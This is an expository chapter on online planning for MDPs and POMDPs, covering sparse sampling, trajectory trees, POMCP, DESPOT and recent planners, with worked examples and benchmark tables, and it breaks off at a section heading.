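The proof starts with a single average. RL Theory's *online planning*, the second part of the lecture, uses Hoeffding's inequality here. If $C$ independent values all lie in a range of width $W$, then the probability that their average is more than $\lambda$ away from the expected value is at most

$$2\,e^{-2C\lambda^2/W^2}.$$

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states. For values between 0 and 10, the condition is $C \ge 50 \ln 40 \approx 184.4$, so 185 samples are enough to keep the error to at most 1 with 95% confidence.

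The algorithm, however, averages values that are themselves estimates. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by introducing an intermediate quantity, the average of the *true* optimal values of the sampled states. Nobody can compute this average, but it is needed only in the proof. It differs from the true expected value by at most $\lambda$, by the inequality. It differs from the average that the algorithm computes by at most $e_{t-1}$, the largest error of any estimate one level further down. Choosing the best action doesn't make this worse, because if every action's estimate is within $e$ of the truth, the largest estimate is within $e$ of the largest true value. Therefore

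$$e_t \le \gamma(\lambda + e_{t-1}), \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Without discounting, the error at the root is at most $H\lambda$, which grows in proportion to the depth $H$. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the planner has to stop at depth $H$ and ignore later rewards. The bound is then $\lambda/(1-\gamma) + \gamma^H V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the second term covers the ignored rewards.

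All the averages must be accurate at once. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. If the proof required accuracy at every state of the problem, this sum would grow with the number of states. RL Theory shows that it is enough to count the nodes in the tree, whose number depends only on the number of actions, $C$ and $H$. The simulator generates the tree's states at random, but the argument still works because the samples drawn at a new state are independent of how the algorithm got there.

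If every estimate at the root is within $e$ of the true value, the chosen action is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The agent can lose this much at each step, so $e$ has to be much smaller than the acceptable total loss.

### The cost

With three actions and $C = 185$ samples per action, each node has 555 children, and a tree of depth 3 has 555³ leaves, or about 171 million. This value of $C$ guarantees 95% confidence only for each average separately. To cover all the averages in the tree at once, $C$ must rise to 1,045, which increases the number of leaves to 31 billion. Even then, the errors of the three levels can add up to 3. Keeping their sum below 1 takes about 11,600 samples per action and 42 trillion leaves.

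The theorem for discounted problems allows for every source of error, and its numbers are far larger. With three actions, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and 56 billion samples per action. The total is about $10^{887}$ simulator calls.

They suggest several ways to save work. Discounting makes errors far from the root matter less, so the planner can take fewer samples there. Taking $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples at depth $i$ reduces the running time to its square root, which would still leave more than $10^{443}$ calls in the example. The planner can also merge nodes at the same depth that contain the same state, so that each level of the tree has at most $N_0$ nodes if the agent can reach only $N_0$ states. A planner with a rough estimate of the value function can use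 it at the leaves in place of zero and search less deeply.

None of this removes the exponential growth in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a maze in which every junction has two exits and only one of the $2^H$ end points contains a reward. The simulator's output contains no clue to the reward's location, so any planner must find it by trial and error. With 20 junctions on each path, there are about a million end points. Methods for longer horizons must therefore use additional knowledge about the problem or accept a weaker guarantee. Selective tree search, for example, runs most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far.

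### When the state is hidden

A POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, but sparse sampling is difficult to apply to it beyond the first level. At the first level, the planner draws a state $s$ from the current belief and calls $G(s,a)$, which returns a next state $s'$, an observation $o$ and a reward. At the second level, the agent will know only $a$ and $o$, so the planner must choose an action that is good on average over all the states the agent might then be in. This requires many states drawn from the updated belief $\tau(b,a,o)$, and the simulator has supplied only one.

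If the planner continues from that one state, it mistakenly plans as if the agent will see the state, as QMDP does. In the tiger problem with two steps to go and an even belief, it would value listening at −1 + 10 = 9, although the true value is −2. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, similarly warns that policies trained by reloading a simulator's saved state may rely on hidden information and do worse when they have only the observations.

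The planner can get more states by rejection sampling, simulating further states drawn from $b$ and keeping only the results whose observation is also $o$. These are exact samples from the updated belief, but each one takes $1/\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ attempts on average. Deeper in the tree, the whole sequence of observations has to match. With ten equally likely observations per step, matching six steps takes a million attempts on average. Jiang points out that the computation needed for exact rejection sampling grows exponentially with the horizon, even if there are only a few possible observations. A planner that can evaluate $Z$ can instead keep every simulated state and weight it, as in the version of sparse sampling by Lim and colleagues.

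Without $Z$, planners usually approximate the belief, and Jiang shows how to choose among approximations using only samples. Running the simulator from the start produces a history and its final hidden state, which is a genuine draw from the belief for that history. To compare two candidate methods, Jiang draws states from both for the same history, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and then uses it to label the genuine state. Over many histories, the better candidate is the one whose states get labels in nearly the same proportions as the genuine states. The number of test histories needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the guarantee assumes that one candidate is exactly right.

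### Reusable trajectory trees

Kearns and colleagues found a way to plan in POMDPs without computing or sampling updated beliefs. Their planner looks for the best policy in a limited class $\Pi$ chosen in advance, such as all policies that depend only on the last few observations.

A trajectory tree lets a planner evaluate many policies with the same simulated data. Simulating each policy separately and comparing average rewards is less efficient, because a run made with one policy is of little use for evaluating another that would soon have chosen a different action. The root of the tree contains a state drawn from the initial belief. The planner calls the simulator once for each action and attaches the results as children, then does the same for each child down to depth $H$. The simulator needs the hidden state at each node to continue the branch, but a policy chooses actions using only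 the observations so far. To score a policy, the planner starts at the root, follows the branch for each action the policy chooses, and adds up the rewards along the path. This path has the same probabilities as an ordinary run of the policy, so the average score over many independent trees is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value.

The planner has to pick one policy and apply it to all the trees, because picking the best path in each tree separately would again use hidden information.

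For a finite class of policies, the number of trees $m$ that gives every policy's value to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is of order

$$m = O\!\left(\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\log|\Pi| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right).$$

The policy with the best average score is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the class. With three actions, two observations and three steps, there are 2,187 policy trees. For total rewards between 0 and 10, $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 569 trajectory trees. Each tree takes 39 simulator calls, so the total is about 22,000. Simulating every policy separately to the same accuracy would take 3.7 million calls. A class of a million policies would need 876 trees.

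The number of trajectory trees needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so even enormous classes need a manageable amount of data. With ten steps there are $3^{1023}$ policy trees, and about 56,000 trajectory trees would be enough to estimate all their values to within 1. Generating them takes five billion simulator calls. But the planner still has to find the best of the $3^{1023}$ policies, and no fast method is known for that in general.

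Many useful classes are infinite, such as all policies that choose between two actions by comparing a weighted sum of sensor readings with a threshold. For these classes, Kearns and colleagues replace $\log|\Pi|$ with a measure based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of histories on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of choices. For the threshold policies, it equals the number of adjustable parameters. A finite set of trees contains finitely many histories, and a class with a small VC dimension can respond to them in relatively few different ways. The number of trees needed again doesn't depend on the number of states. The guarantee covers only policies in the class, so if they are all bad, the planner will still choose a bad policy, though one close to the best in the class.

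The method also works with a much weaker simulator that always restarts from the initial state, takes random actions and returns only the observable history. The amount of data needed still grows exponentially with the horizon, because a random run is less likely to match a given policy's actions over more steps. With three actions, one run in 27 matches over three steps, but only one in 59,049 over ten.

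Later theory has made the connection between the class of policies and the type of access more precise. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies MDPs with very many states and the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can together reach at a single step in any deterministic problem. With three actions and a run of $H$ steps, the spanning capacity is 3 if each policy repeats one fixed action throughout, and $3^H$ if the class contains all policies. Li proves that the spanning capacity determines how much data the planner needs in the worst case if it has global or local access. If the planner can only restart from the beginning, a small spanning capacity no longer guarantees that it needs little data.

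### Longer horizons

A full trajectory tree with two actions and a hundred steps would have more than $10^{30}$ nodes. But one policy follows only one path through each tree, so the planner can create each node only when a policy first reaches it. Scoring a policy on 569 trees then takes at most 56,900 simulator calls. The planner can start with one policy, make small changes and keep those that raise the average score. Kearns and colleagues recommend this kind of local search, although it can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves.

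A method by Ng and Jordan assumes a stronger simulator, one that takes its random numbers as input. The planner draws several lists of random numbers in advance and tests every policy on the same lists. The number of lists it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. A program that draws its random numbers internally must first be rewritten to accept them as input.

Another approach is to plan with macro-actions, which are sequences of many small moves. If a robot needs 300 moves and has two options for each, there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences. If it instead chooses six macro-actions of 50 moves each, from 20 candidates each time, there are only 64 million. The difficulty is finding good candidates, because a poor set may not contain any route to the goal.

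In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) generate the candidates while the robot is operating. Their planner, ROP-RAS3, draws a possible current state from the belief and then draws a target, such as the goal or a landmark where the robot can find its position. A motion planner treats the state as known and finds an obstacle-free path from it to the target, which becomes a macro-action. Earlier motion planners could take tens of seconds to find one path, but this one checks many positions in parallel and can find tens of thousands of paths per second.

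ROP-RAS3 also changes the maximisation in Bellman's recursion. Most planners of this type try every available action at each belief, which is slow with many macro-actions and impossible with continuous ones. Liang and colleagues start from a reference policy $\bar\pi$, here the random procedure that generates the paths, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent's choices depart from it. The best value for this modified problem is

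$$V(b) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\pi}\!\left[e^{\eta Q(b,a)}\right],$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The right-hand side contains an average over actions, so the planner can estimate it from a sample of them. In their experiments $\eta$ is 0.2. If the reference policy chooses equally between an action worth 10 and one worth 0, the formula gives 7.2, which lies between the average of 5 and the maximum of 10. For values of 100 and 0 it gives 96.5, so with large rewards the result is close to ordinary maximisation.

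The solution can be worse than the true optimum if the reference policy rarely suggests good actions. Liang and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified version of the planner. The bound depends on the number of sampled actions instead of the total number of actions, but it still grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. The simplified version weights its samples with $Z$, whereas ROP-RAS3 builds its tree from simulator output alone, so the proof doesn't cover the planner used in the experiments.

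Liang and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task. One comparison method is a conventional tree search that gets its macro-actions from the same source, and another follows the motion planner's paths. The table shows success rates. Where they tested two rules for choosing targets, it shows the result for the better rule.

| Task | Fewest moves, without uncertainty | ROP-RAS3 | Tree search with macro-actions | Motion planner alone |
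|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze, with position readings only near landmarks | 100 | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Four drones chasing a target | 20 | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| Robot arm looking for an unknown goal | 50 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Robot arm scanning for obstacles on a table | 80 | 80% | 27% | 0% |
| Robot arm clearing a shelf to fetch a can | 300 | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The shelf task has a 35-dimensional state, and ROP-RAS3 took about nine seconds to plan each time. Fast motion planning alone does not explain its advantage, since the tree search had the same source of macro-actions. Success also depended heavily on how targets were chosen. ROP-RAS3 achieved its 70% success rate with a hand-written rule that targets informative places when the belief is uncertain and the goal otherwise. With a simpler rule that ignores the belief, it succeeded in 23% of runs, even with three times as many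 simulations. In a separate test with 300 randomly placed obstacles, ROP-RAS3 with the belief-dependent rule reached the goal in 50% of runs, against 10% for tree search, but its average reward was no better.

The researchers also tested the planner on a real wheeled robot that had to cross a laboratory while a pedestrian walked through its path. In a few trials, ROP-RAS3 consistently steered behind the pedestrian and reached the goal. The robot bumped into the pedestrian when it used the motion planner alone, and ran into tables when it used the tree search.

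## Battleship and Pac-Man: tree search with a simulator

In the game of Battleship, a player fires at the cells of a ten-by-ten grid to sink hidden ships, and learns after each shot only whether it hit. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) treats this game as a POMDP with about $10^{18}$ states, so an exact belief would be too large to store or update. The paper's planner, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), uses a simulator to choose actions and track the belief. It also played a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states.

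Sparse sampling simulates every action equally often, however bad it looks. POMCP runs one simulation at a time and uses the earlier results to choose what to simulate next. This approach, called Monte Carlo tree search, had already done very well in the board game Go, where both players see the whole board. The planner can stop at any time and return the action that looks best so far.

### One simulation, step by step

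POMCP builds a tree in which each node stands for a history. At each node $h$ it stores the number of visits $N(h)$, the number of times $N(h,a)$ it has tried each action $a$, and the average total reward $Q(h,a)$ that followed. It also stores the states that simulations were in when they passed through the node.

A tiny version of Battleship shows how the tree grows. A ship two cells long lies in a row of four cells, so it covers cells 1–2, 2–3 or 3–4, each with probability one third. Each shot has a reward of −1, and the game ends when the player has hit both cells of the ship. The best plan starts with cell 2 or cell 3 and takes 2.67 shots on average. Suppose POMCP has run 40 simulations from the start of the game and begins another.

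It first draws a state from the belief, say a ship on cells 2–3. It then chooses an action with a rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"):

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \left[ Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}} \right].$$

The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the planner tries every action at least once. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest and lowest total rewards in trial runs. This gives $c = 2$ here, because a game takes between two and four shots. With invented results for the first 40 simulations, the calculation is:

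| Cell | Times tried | Average total reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −3.50 | 1.36 | −2.14 |
| 2 | 14 | −3.00 | 1.03 | −1.97 |
| 3 | 10 | −3.10 | 1.21 | −1.89 |
| 4 | 8 | −3.50 | 1.36 | −2.14 |

The planner fires at cell 3, although cell 2 has the better average. The simulator returns a hit, and the simulation moves to the node for the history "cell 3, hit". That node already exists, so the planner applies UCB1 again with the numbers stored there. Suppose it picks cell 4, which is a miss.

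No earlier simulation has produced the history "cell 3, hit, cell 4, miss", so the planner adds one node for it and finishes the game with a rollout, choosing the remaining actions by a simple policy such as firing at random. Here the rollout fires at cell 1 and misses, then hits cell 2, and the game ends with a total reward of −4.

Finally, the planner updates the averages along the path. At the root, cell 3 now has 11 tries and an average of −3.18. At the node "cell 3, hit", the average for cell 4 now includes a result of −3, the reward from that point on. The next simulation will start with cell 2, which now has the highest sum.

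The early averages are too low because they include many random shots. Sparse sampling passes the value of the best action up the tree, whereas POMCP passes up the result of whatever action it tried. But as visits accumulate, UCB1 spends a growing share of the simulations on the good actions, so the averages approach the values of good plans. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, without the bonus. After the real observation arrives, the matching node becomes the new root and the planner discards the other branches.

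### Why the states at a node follow the belief

UCB1 uses only the numbers stored at the node, which are the same whichever state the simulation has drawn. POMCP therefore avoids the mistake of planning as if the agent could see the state. It also means that the states arriving at a node are samples from the correct belief for that history. The probability that a simulation takes action $a$ at the root, receives observation $o$ and ends up in state $s'$ is

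$$\Pr(\text{choose } a)\; Z(o \mid a,s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The first factor is the same for every $s'$, so among the simulations that reach the node for $a$ and $o$, the share in each state is proportional to the rest of the expression. The rest is Bayes' rule before normalisation, so the states that reach the node follow $\tau(b,a,o)$. The same argument applies to each level below. In the small game, half of the simulations at "cell 3, hit" have a ship on cells 2–3, half have one on cells 3–4, and none has one on cells 1–2.

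Sparse sampling had difficulty here because a single simulation gives only one state per history. POMCP runs thousands of simulations through the same node, and each adds another sampled state. Deeper nodes receive fewer samples because the simulations spread over more histories.

### Updating the belief by rejection

After a real shot, the new root may contain only a few states from the search. POMCP can add more by rejection sampling. This was too slow deep inside a sparse sampling tree, but here it has to match only the one real observation. The planner repeatedly picks an old particle at random, simulates the action the agent took, and keeps the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, until it has $K$ new particles.

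The method never needs a value of $T$ or $Z$. The planner only has to check whether two observations are the same. It pays for this with extra simulator calls. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p = \Pr(o \mid b,a)$, where $b$ is the belief represented by the old particles. The expected number of attempts for one particle is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p = \frac{1}{p},$$

so the expected number of simulator calls for $K$ particles is

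$$\frac{K}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The denominator is the normaliser from Bayes' rule. If a shot has a one-in-seven chance of hitting, collecting a thousand particles takes about 1,170 simulator calls after a miss and 7,000 after a hit. The agent therefore needs more calls after a surprising observation, which is also when it has most to learn.

An observation $o$ occurs with probability $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$, and the update that follows takes an average of $K/\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ simulator calls, so each possible observation contributes exactly $K$ calls to the overall average. The expected number of calls per update is therefore $K$ times the number of possible observations, however likely each one is. Battleship has two observations, so an update with 1,000 particles takes 2,000 calls on average. Pac-Man has up to 1,024, so the average can reach about a million calls, although most updates take far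 fewer and a few rare ones account for most of the total. The method fails with continuous observations because an exact match has probability zero.

### Running out of particles

A set of particles can also lose the true state, which is called particle deprivation. Battleship is especially prone to it because each particle is a complete placement of the fleet and the ships don't move. A rejection update can copy or discard placements but can't create new ones. If the agent starts with 10,000 different placements and receives five observations that each had a one-in-seven chance, on average fewer than one of them survives. Once no particle can produce the real observation, the update never finishes. The robot in the corridor had the same problem when its normaliser was zero.

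Silver and Veness dealt with this by reinvigoration, which adds new particles by changing existing ones. After each real step, they added one new particle for every 16 simulations in the search. In Battleship, the program swapped two ships of different sizes, moved two small ships into the place of a larger one, or moved up to four ships to random new positions. It kept the result if the placement was legal. In Pac-Man, it moved one or two ghosts to random positions and kept the result if it agreed with the latest observation.

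These rules depend on a good deal of knowledge about the two games that a black-box simulator doesn't supply. A programmer had to know what a ship or a ghost is, which parts of the state are likely to be wrong, and how to test the changed state. The new particles are also no longer exact samples from the belief. For example, a ghost's new position may fit the latest observation but contradict what the agent saw three steps earlier.

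### The results of 2010

Silver and Veness compared POMCP with a simpler planner that used the same kind of belief update but built no tree. The simpler planner ran rollouts for each action and picked the one with the best average. They also tested both planners with and without "preferred actions", which are hints about sensible moves for the rollouts and for new nodes in the tree.

The first problem, RockSample, was an established benchmark. A robot drives over a grid with several rocks, each either good or bad. The reward is 10 for sampling a good rock and −10 for sampling a bad one. The robot can test a rock from a distance with a sensor that gets less reliable as the distance grows. A grid of 11 by 11 cells with 11 rocks has 121 × 2¹¹ = 247,808 states. The table shows average discounted rewards with preferred actions and one second of planning per move. SARSOP, the offline point-based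 solver, had an explicit model and about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance.

| States | Rollouts only | POMCP | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,544 | 9.46 | 20.71 | 21.39 |
| 247,808 | 8.70 | 20.01 | 21.56 |
| 7,372,800 | 7.56 | 15.32 | could not run |

Tree search scored more than twice as high as plain rollouts in all three versions. On the middle version, POMCP came within about 7% of SARSOP's score, and Silver and Veness report that it matched SARSOP when it had four seconds per move.

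In Battleship, the agent loses 1 for each shot and gains 100 for sinking the whole fleet. POMCP finished in more than 50 fewer moves than random play, and in more than 25 fewer than a player that fires at random but avoids cells where no ship can be, which Silver and Veness say is how many people play. Ships may not touch, even diagonally, so a hit rules out the cells diagonally next to it. The version of POMCP without preferred actions was not given this rule, but it inferred the rule from its simulations and, with more simulations, did almost as well as the version with preferred actions.

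In Battleship, rollouts without a tree did nearly as well as tree search, because the actions differ only slightly in value while the results of individual games vary widely. Most of the improvement over random play must therefore have come from the belief. An agent that knows where the ships are likely to be can play well by looking one shot ahead.

In the Pac-Man problem, which Silver and Veness call PocMan, the agent moves through a maze of 17 by 19 cells, eats food pellets and avoids four ghosts. After each move it receives only ten yes-or-no signals. Four tell it whether it sees a ghost in each direction, four whether it feels a wall in each direction, one whether it hears a ghost nearby and one whether it smells food. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet, and loses 1 for each step and 100 for being caught. Each of the four power pills lets it eat ghosts for 15 steps, at 25 points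 per ghost.

| | Rollouts only | POMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Without preferred actions | 130 | 260 |
| With preferred actions | 230 | over 300 |

In Pac-Man, POMCP's tree search scored twice as high as plain rollouts when neither used preferred actions. Adding preferred actions (running from ghosts, or chasing them after eating a power pill) improved plain rollouts far more than POMCP. Even without preferred actions, POMCP's belief depended on the hand-written rule for moving ghosts, although Silver and Veness describe those results as using no domain knowledge.

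### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Silver and Veness proved that the estimated value of each history below the current one converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows, provided the horizon is finite, $c$ is suitable and the belief is correct. The bias after $N(h)$ visits is of order $\log N(h)/N(h)$. They treated each history as a state of an ordinary MDP, showed that POMCP's simulations have the same probabilities as simulations of that MDP, and then applied an existing theorem about UCT, which is tree search with UCB1 when states are visible.

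The theorem assumes a correct belief, so it applies to the search but not to the particle approximation of the belief, which approaches the true belief only as $K$ grows without limit. If the true state is missing from the particles, more simulations make the planner converge to the best action for the wrong belief.

Convergence in the limit also does not guarantee fast convergence. Ye and colleagues made up a very small problem to show how badly UCT can do. A person stands at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and calling for rescue gives −20 minus the current position. The best plan is to walk across, for a discounted reward of −7.40. POMCP called for rescue immediately and scored −20. The early simulations that went forward usually ended with a call for rescue further along the bridge, where the reward is lower, so going forward looked like a mistake.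 Increasing the exploration constant helped only a little. The problem has fewer than 180,000 possible plans, so a program could solve it by listing them all.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, had analysed an extreme case of the same trap. A chain has $D$ decisions. Leaving at the first gives a reward of $(D-1)/D$, leaving at the second gives $(D-2)/D$, and so on, but staying to the end gives 1. Until the planner has found the end, each further step looks worse by $1/D$. It goes on only when the exploration bonus makes up this difference. In their version of UCB1, if a node has $n$ visits and the next node along the chain has $m$, this requires

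$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{m}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge e^{\,m/(2D^2)}.$$

With ten decisions, a node needs at least 22,000 visits before the next node in the chain gets its 2,000th. The node before it needs about $10^{47}$ visits before it gets those 22,000. The time until the planner first reaches the end of the chain is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with $D$.

The theorem about UCT also turned out to have a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out that its proof treats certain results as independent when they are not. The rewards that a node receives depend on choices further down the tree, and those choices keep changing as the search learns. The logarithmic bonus relies on large errors in the averages being exponentially rare, which is unlikely to be true even for a single node with fixed rewards. Shah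 and colleagues proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to

$$\frac{N(h)^{1/4}}{N(h,a)^{1/2}}.$$

This bonus grows faster than the logarithmic one. As visits to a node increase from ten thousand to a hundred million, $N(h)^{1/4}$ rises from 10 to 100, while $\sqrt{\ln N(h)}$ rises from 3.0 to 4.3. The planner therefore returns to neglected actions more often. Shah and colleagues note that the Go program AlphaGo Zero already used a similar bonus, $N(h)^{1/2}/N(h,a)$. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses polynomial bonuses, in a method for risk-averse agents.

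Silver and Veness relied on the UCT theorem, so the gap affected their proof too. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, put the new bonus into POMCP and proved a bound on the error after any number of simulations. They assume that every possible observation has at least some minimum probability.

The new bonus repairs the proof, but the worst case is still slow. Coquelin and Munos had tried a bonus of the same form on their chain and found that the waiting time could still be doubly exponential in the depth. They also proposed bonuses that avoid such long waits by exploring much more, but these can waste time on easy problems where ordinary UCT quickly finds the better branch.

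POMCP also has more common difficulties. *POrTAL* (2025) notes that when rewards are many steps away, few rollouts receive any reward, so the planner has little to guide it. The error of an average also shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many. According to *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026), this slow improvement becomes a serious problem when the belief has many dimensions, because the simulated rewards then vary more.

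### DESPOT: planning on fixed scenarios

Ye and colleagues proposed a planner called DESPOT ("determinized sparse partially observable tree") that replaces UCB1 with a more cautious search. Before planning, it draws $K$ scenarios. Each consists of a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that settles every later chance event, so the scenario and the actions together determine the outcome. DESPOT therefore needs a simulator that accepts its random numbers as input, like the one Ng and Jordan assumed.

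The tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one of $K$ scenarios, so it has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes at depth $D$ instead of $(|A||O|)^D$. For three steps of PocMan with 100 scenarios, that is about 6,400 nodes instead of 69 billion.

Even this tree is usually too large to build in full, so DESPOT grows it along promising paths and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each node. The lower bound comes from simulating a default policy. The upper bound can come from an easier problem, for example one in which the agent sees the state. At each step down the tree, the planner follows the action with the highest upper bound and then the observation whose bounds contribute most to the uncertainty at the root. It stops when the bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out. DESPOT found the best plan on the dark bridge. The upper bound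 for walking forward stays high until the planner has explored that route, so a few bad results don't make it abandon the route early.

A plan computed from a fixed set of scenarios may fit those scenarios and fail on others. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with an adventurer in a row of five cells who can drive towards a treasure at the far end. Each move wrecks the vehicle with probability 0.5, with a penalty of 10, and the best policy is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the value of the treasure. When the treasure had two possible values, planning with 500 scenarios always gave the right answer. With 50 possible values, about half of the computed plans had the adventurer drive, because the scenarios were split among 50 observations and in some of these small groups the vehicle happened to survive.

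DESPOT guards against this by subtracting a penalty for the size of the plan. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\hat V_\pi(b) - \lambda\,|\pi|,$$

where $\hat V_\pi(b)$ is the average reward over the scenarios, $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points in the policy tree, and $\lambda$ is a constant tuned in advance. A larger plan is worthwhile only if it improves the average enough. Where it doesn't, the agent falls back on the default policy. In the version with 50 values, the penalty raised the adventurer's average reward from −6.06 to 0, the best possible result. In PocMan, it raised the score from 270 to 318.

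Ye and colleagues also proved that the number of scenarios needed for a near-optimal result is of order $|\pi|\ln(|\pi||A||O|)$, where $|\pi|$ is the size of a near-optimal policy $\pi$. Problems with a small near-optimal policy therefore need few scenarios, even if they have many states and observations.

In the experiments, each online planner had one second per move. In Laser Tag, the problem with the most observations, a robot that is unsure of its own position chases a moving target. A laser measures distances in eight directions, which gives about 1.5 million possible observations.

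| Problem | POMCP | DESPOT | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 12,544 states | 16.80 | 20.93 | 21.47 |
| RockSample, 247,808 states | 18.10 | 21.75 | 21.56 |
| RockSample, 7,372,800 states | 12.23 | 18.64 | could not run |
| Laser Tag | −19.58 | −8.45 | could not run |
| PocMan | 294 | 318 | could not run |
| Dark bridge | −20.00 | −7.40 | −7.40 |

POMCP scored lower on RockSample in the rerun than in 2010, possibly because the settings and computers differed. DESPOT also beat the 2010 scores, so its lead doesn't depend on the rerun. Some of the lead may come from the default policies, since DESPOT can use rules based on the most likely state, whereas POMCP's rollouts must work from the history. In PocMan, where both used the same default policy, DESPOT's advantage was only 8%.

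The team also ran DESPOT in real time on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians, where the planner had to account for each person's intentions. DESPOT was a core part of the system that won a 2015 robotics challenge in mine detection. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses it to supply good actions to a method that builds a policy and checks it with formal verification software.

DESPOT's search needs only a simulator, but its belief update also needs the observation probabilities $Z$. After each real observation, a standard particle filter weights every particle by $Z$. This takes one simulator call per particle, however unlikely the observation is.

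### Planners of 2025 and 2026

POMCP and DESPOT must replan after every move, which a device with little power or time may not be able to do. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* describes a planner that uses simulations to compute a complete policy in advance. It searches with UCB1, as POMCP does, but merges a new node with an existing one when their beliefs are nearly the same. This turns the tree into a graph, which, like the plan graph for the tiger problem, may contain loops. The designer can inspect the graph before using it, and the agent only has to follow its arrows.

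The planner gives each new node thousands of particles from the start so that it can compare beliefs reliably. It merges two nodes if the absolute differences between their beliefs' probabilities add up to less than a threshold, such as 0.1. A higher threshold makes the graph smaller and the search faster, but the policy gets worse because the agent treats different situations alike.

In the tests, graph search had one to six hours to compute in advance, and the online planners had three seconds per move. POMCPOW is a successor to POMCP for continuous problems.

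| Problem | Graph search | DESPOT | POMCPOW | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 12,544 states | 21.13 | 21.08 | 20.55 | 21.45 |
| RockSample, 247,808 states | 19.24 | 20.55 | 19.51 | 21.56 |
| RockSample, 7,372,800 states | 16.28 | 18.32 | 16.57 | could not run |
| Laser Tag | −19.42 | −9.14 | −9.46 | could not run |

On the largest RockSample problem, which SARSOP can't handle, graph search performs about as well as POMCPOW but worse than DESPOT. Its standard errors are more than 1, so small differences mean little. In Laser Tag, graph search failed to find a policy that catches the target. A policy computed in advance must cover every observation, so the planner grouped the 1.5 million laser readings into a few clusters, which probably mixed readings that call for different actions. Nobody has proved that the method converges.

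Other recent planners use graphics processors to run many simulations at once. UCB1 is hard to run in parallel because each choice depends on the results of earlier simulations. VOPP, the planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025), instead draws actions at random from a policy that improves as the search goes on, and replaces the maximum in Bellman's recursion with a smooth formula similar to the one in ROP-RAS3. It runs up to 60,000 simulations in parallel.

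They tested it on a RockSample problem with about 170 billion states and 625 joint actions, in which two robots share a 20-by-20 grid with 20 rocks. They also tested it on a navigation task with about $10^{39}$ states, in which a robot with an incomplete map has to find the open gate in a wall. HyP-DESPOT is a parallel version of DESPOT. The rewards below come from runs in which each planner had one second per move.

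| Planner | Two-robot RockSample, reward | Navigation, reward | Navigation, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 58.8 | 11.9 | 94% |
| HyP-DESPOT | 47.9 | 9.3 | 77% |
| DESPOT | 20.9 | 8.7 | 75% |
| POMCP | 6.7 | −0.5 | 21% |

With only a hundredth of a second per move, VOPP scored 31.1 on the two-robot problem, more than DESPOT and POMCP achieved with ten seconds. Even at equal time per move, the planners did not have equal computing power, because DESPOT and POMCP ran only on the CPU. POMCP struggled partly because the problem has 625 actions. UCB1 tries every action once at a node before it repeats any, so much of the search is spent on these first tries. Like DESPOT, VOPP searches with a simulator and updates its real belief with a weighted particle filter.

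POMCP also did badly in a three-dimensional maze where the robot's position was poorly known. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025), which introduced the method behind VOPP, reports that POMCP reached the goal in 7% to 13% of runs with two to ten seconds of planning per move. The new method reached it in 75% to 88% of runs with the same planning times. A simple heuristic without planning succeeded in 29%.

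## Light-Dark navigation: why continuous observations need a density

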